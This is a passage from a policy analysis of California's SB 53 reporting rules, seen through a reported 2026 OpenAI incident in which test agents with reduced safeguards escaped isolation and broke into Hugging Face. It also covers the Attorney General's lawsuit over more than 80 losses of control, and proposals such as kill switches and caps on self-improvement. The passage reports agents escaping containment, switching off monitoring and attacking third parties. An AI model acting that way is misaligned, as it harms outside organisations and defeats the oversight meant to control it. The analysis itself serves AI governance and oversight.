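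*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, while California officials considered it below their threshold. The EU's Code of Practice counts a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even when nobody is hurt. EU rules do not require an independent external investigation after a report, according to GovAI, so officials may learn that an incident happened but not why.

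### What could the internal-use summary have told Cal OES?

If OpenAI files at the end of each calendar quarter, one summary was due on 30 June, shortly before the attack, and the next on 30 September. The second would have arrived 71 days after OpenAI's public announcement and 35 days after it published a report on the incident on 26 August. The main facts would therefore have been public before OpenAI had to report them confidentially to the state.

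Even then, the summary need not have mentioned the break-in, because it only has to cover assessments of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI investigated whether similar agents could cause a disaster, it should have sent Cal OES a summary of that work. But if it investigated only how the agents escaped and how to contain future ones, it could argue that it had nothing to send.

The June filing is more interesting because it could have served as a warning. If the complaint is right, there were signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says it did not know, and a company can't summarise what it has missed. A good summary could still have helped by describing the test conditions: how many agents ran with reduced safeguards, what separated them from the internet, and when the company had last tried to defeat its own isolation. An expert at Cal OES might then have asked why nobody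 had attacked the test environment recently. SB 53 does not require any of these details, and the agency could not have compelled OpenAI to answer.

This analysis assumes that testing a model counts as "internal use", a term the act doesn't define. The arguments for that reading are that running a model for any purpose is using it in the ordinary sense, and that OpenAI itself describes the evaluations as internal. An agent with tools and a route to the internet can also do the same damage during a test as it can while fixing software for an engineer.

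The contrary argument relies on the definition of catastrophic risk, which lists developing, storing, using and deploying a model separately. A company could count testing as development and apply "use" only to work that staff want done. OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, which fits this narrower reading, although the request concerned incident monitoring, not the summaries.

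The act must be interpreted liberally, so the better reading includes tests. Developers often remove a model's safeguards during tests, so excluding them would leave out some of the most dangerous work in a laboratory. But the company first decides what to file, and Cal OES might not know what it had left out. Legislators could settle whether tests are included by adding one sentence to the act.

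### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Constantin reports that the company defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

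That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover cases where agents compromised only OpenAI's own infrastructure or switched off the company's monitoring, since no third party would be involved. Those events may be better early warnings, because they show a weakness before anyone outside the company is harmed. The separate request for stronger cybersecurity might help prevent them, but it would not necessarily ensure that the state learned of them.

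Monitoring informs outsiders only if someone has to report the results. If the amendment made the new incidents reportable, Cal OES would learn of them, and the public would get anonymised totals in the agency's annual report. If it required only monitoring, developers would learn more about their own models, but outsiders would learn little.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One expert in the article suggests that new duties could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI said its own stronger test security had required "substantial engineering work" and computing power, and had delayed research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said that rivals might find such demands harder to meet.

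A rule can be justified even if a company benefits from it. The objection supports limiting costly requirements to developers whose models could do this kind of damage, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous test unreported, since an incident report costs far less than a secure test environment.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

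The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. But such a claim is different from an action for SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The choice of laws makes sense because Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while section 22757.15 provides only for a civil penalty. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and departures from a published framework, but under the older laws Bonta doesn't have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or that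 the policies appeared in the framework.

The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted violations by the number of people a statement misled.

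According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office in the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the total depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control. Still, the public learned of them through a subpoena and a lawsuit, not through either of SB 53's two tracks.

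The subpoena also had limits. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to detail every incident it knew about. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

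That last point is partly fair, since other laboratories have disclosed escapes too. It also suggests that a lawsuit against one company is a poor substitute for regular reporting. Bonta's office learned the number for OpenAI after a publicised attack gave it reason to ask. Without a broader reporting rule, officials would have to suspect something at each of the other developers before questioning them separately.

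### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom had meanwhile begun a review of the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and send him recommendations by 16 November. The agency had to examine whether these four changes were feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits
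- having such organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, including the recent ones

The second item is the most relevant to the two tracks. SB 53 requires companies to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but not to file complete risk assessments with anyone. The closest document they file is the confidential internal-use summary. If the proposal refers to that summary, a verifier could check it against the company's own records, which neither the public nor Cal OES can do now. If it refers to the underlying assessments, the state would first have to require companies to file them.

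The order relies on a system that does not yet exist. Newsom signed two laws in September to create it, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. One establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the safety of AI models and systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The executive order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations applying to be verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to take the first steps in a further set of duties. Even if legislators made verification compulsory early in 2027, the first certified organisation might not be ready for months.

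### The November recommendations

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford and Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises proposals that go well beyond the four in the executive order.

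The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would change the basic design of SB 53, under which each large developer writes its own protocols. A state standard would let verifiers judge whether a company's protocols are adequate, which they cannot do if they check only whether the company followed them.

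Verification would give readers better grounds for believing a transparency report, but not necessarily any new facts. Larch's thin report could still consist of the sentence "Larch reached no threshold". An outside check matters more for the confidential summaries, because journalists and researchers can't read them to find errors. Cal OES would also learn more if verifiers sent it their findings and not just a certificate.

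The report also recommends wider incident reporting. This would mainly inform the state rather than the public, since incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act. It would also improve the anonymised annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, the annual report could list none for 2026, although one company has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control in testing.

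On internal research, the report calls for transparency about automated AI research and recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. This would fill a gap in the current summaries, which do not have to mention research speed.

The governor's summary doesn't specify who would receive the new information. If companies had to publish it, Californians would for the first time have a right to regular findings about one kind of internal use. If companies sent it to Cal OES in confidence, the state would know more, but the public would still have to rely on voluntary reports such as Anthropic's. Anthropic has already redacted research details, saying they could help competitors, so companies would probably favour confidentiality.

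Other proposals would give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

Officials could use a shutdown power only if they knew about the danger in time. OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, so even officials with full authority to stop the agents would not have known to do so. The company would have to detect such an attack faster before a shutdown power could help.

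The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, published eight days earlier, is more cautious. It treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and warns that premature rules could entrench ineffective measures while delay could leave people exposed to serious harm. It still advises California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. It also raises the problem of how officials should sort incident reports by urgency, which would grow if Cal OES began to receive dozens from each company.

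Other contributors besides Michael Chen have changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Both moved after doing the work, and the advice to widen incident reporting does not obviously favour either company.

### The bills of December 2026

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced two relevant bills on or shortly before 7 December.

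Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. SB 53 requires a summary only if an assessment exists, so AB 1 would remove a developer's easiest reason for sending nothing. The assessment would also come earlier, when it is more useful. A model that staff began using on 5 January would need an assessment by then, even if Cal OES did not receive the summary until 31 March.

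AB 1 would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the losses of control in summer 2026. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour instead of 24 if lives were at imminent risk. The shorter deadlines should give officials a better chance to respond, but companies would also file some reports before they understood what had happened, which would make follow-up reports more important.

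The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. METR's reviews, by contrast, depended on each company's consent and on terms the company could withdraw. Cal OES could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to require disclosure of information about it. Such an order might direct a company to inform the agency, the public or both, so how much the public learned would depend on the final wording and on how the agency used it.

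AB 1 would also define a large frontier developer by its spending on frontier research, with a threshold of $100 million a year, instead of by its revenue. Currently, a well-funded laboratory with no sales yet could avoid filing internal-use summaries, even though it is the kind of company most likely to keep its best model in-house.

The second bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of their computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could spend on recursive self-improvement. Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have proposed it, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports. The agency would need technical staff to set the caps, since that is much harder than storing summaries.

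The proposals would affect the public, the state and the reliability of the documents differently:

| Proposal | What the public sees | What the state sees | How far readers can trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request on models in training or evaluation | Little change | More, if developers must report what their monitoring finds | Little change |
| Independent verification | No new documents, unless verifiers publish | More, if verifiers send their findings | More |
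| Wider definition of a critical safety incident | Fuller anonymised totals once a year | More | Little change |
| Transparency into automated research | More, if companies must publish it | More | Little change without verification |
| Emergency shutdown power | No change | No change | No change; the state gains a power to act |
| AB 1 | Possibly more, through emergency orders | More, and sooner | More, through state-assigned evaluators |
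| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Depends on who receives the monthly reports | More, if they go to Cal OES | More, through verification |

### Objections to going further

The objection about cost is strongest against the November report because it recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. A small firm might be unable to afford compulsory testing at every stage of development, even if its models posed no serious danger. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by placing its heavier duties on large developers, and AB 1 would reserve its strictest requirements for companies that spend at least $100 million on frontier research.

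Industry groups warned in 2025 that thieves might target the confidential documents at Cal OES. More detailed and frequent filings would make the agency's portal a more attractive target, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a technology company's systems without human direction. Having evaluators read sensitive records at the developer's premises would reduce the risk, since the state would not need its own copy of everything, but officials would depend more heavily on the evaluators.

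Critics of state regulation also object to having fifty sets of rules. The White House's national AI policy framework of March 2026 argued that "onerous" state laws stifle innovation, according to AI Law Wiki. The objection to multiple sets of rules is stronger for testing standards than for incident reports, because a company can send several governments much the same account of an event. It would be stronger still if a federal law offered equivalent protection, but Newsom's September order justified state action partly on the grounds that Congress had failed to act.

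### New York and Illinois

Other states have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, keeps a similar filing on internal use. Large developers send it to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, rather than to a disaster agency. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Officials will learn of incidents sooner than under California's 15-day deadline, but only of those that meet the definition.

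Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, addresses reliability more directly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill.

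An auditor can compare a company's statements with records that officials never see. Even if Illinois received only a summary about internal use, an audit could reveal that the company had skipped a test or ignored a bad result. Californians might benefit too, because the same companies publish frameworks in both states. But an annual audit carried out in 2028 might examine an escape that happened many months earlier, so prompt incident reports would still be needed.

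### Federal pre-emption

SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the March framework identified some that federal law might override. Neither document overrides a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

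The federal government is developing its own incident reporting process. In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting these incidents to federal officials. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

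If Cal OES accepted a standard from that process in place of the state's own, California might stop receiving incident reports directly while its legislators were trying to expand them. It would still receive the internal-use summaries.
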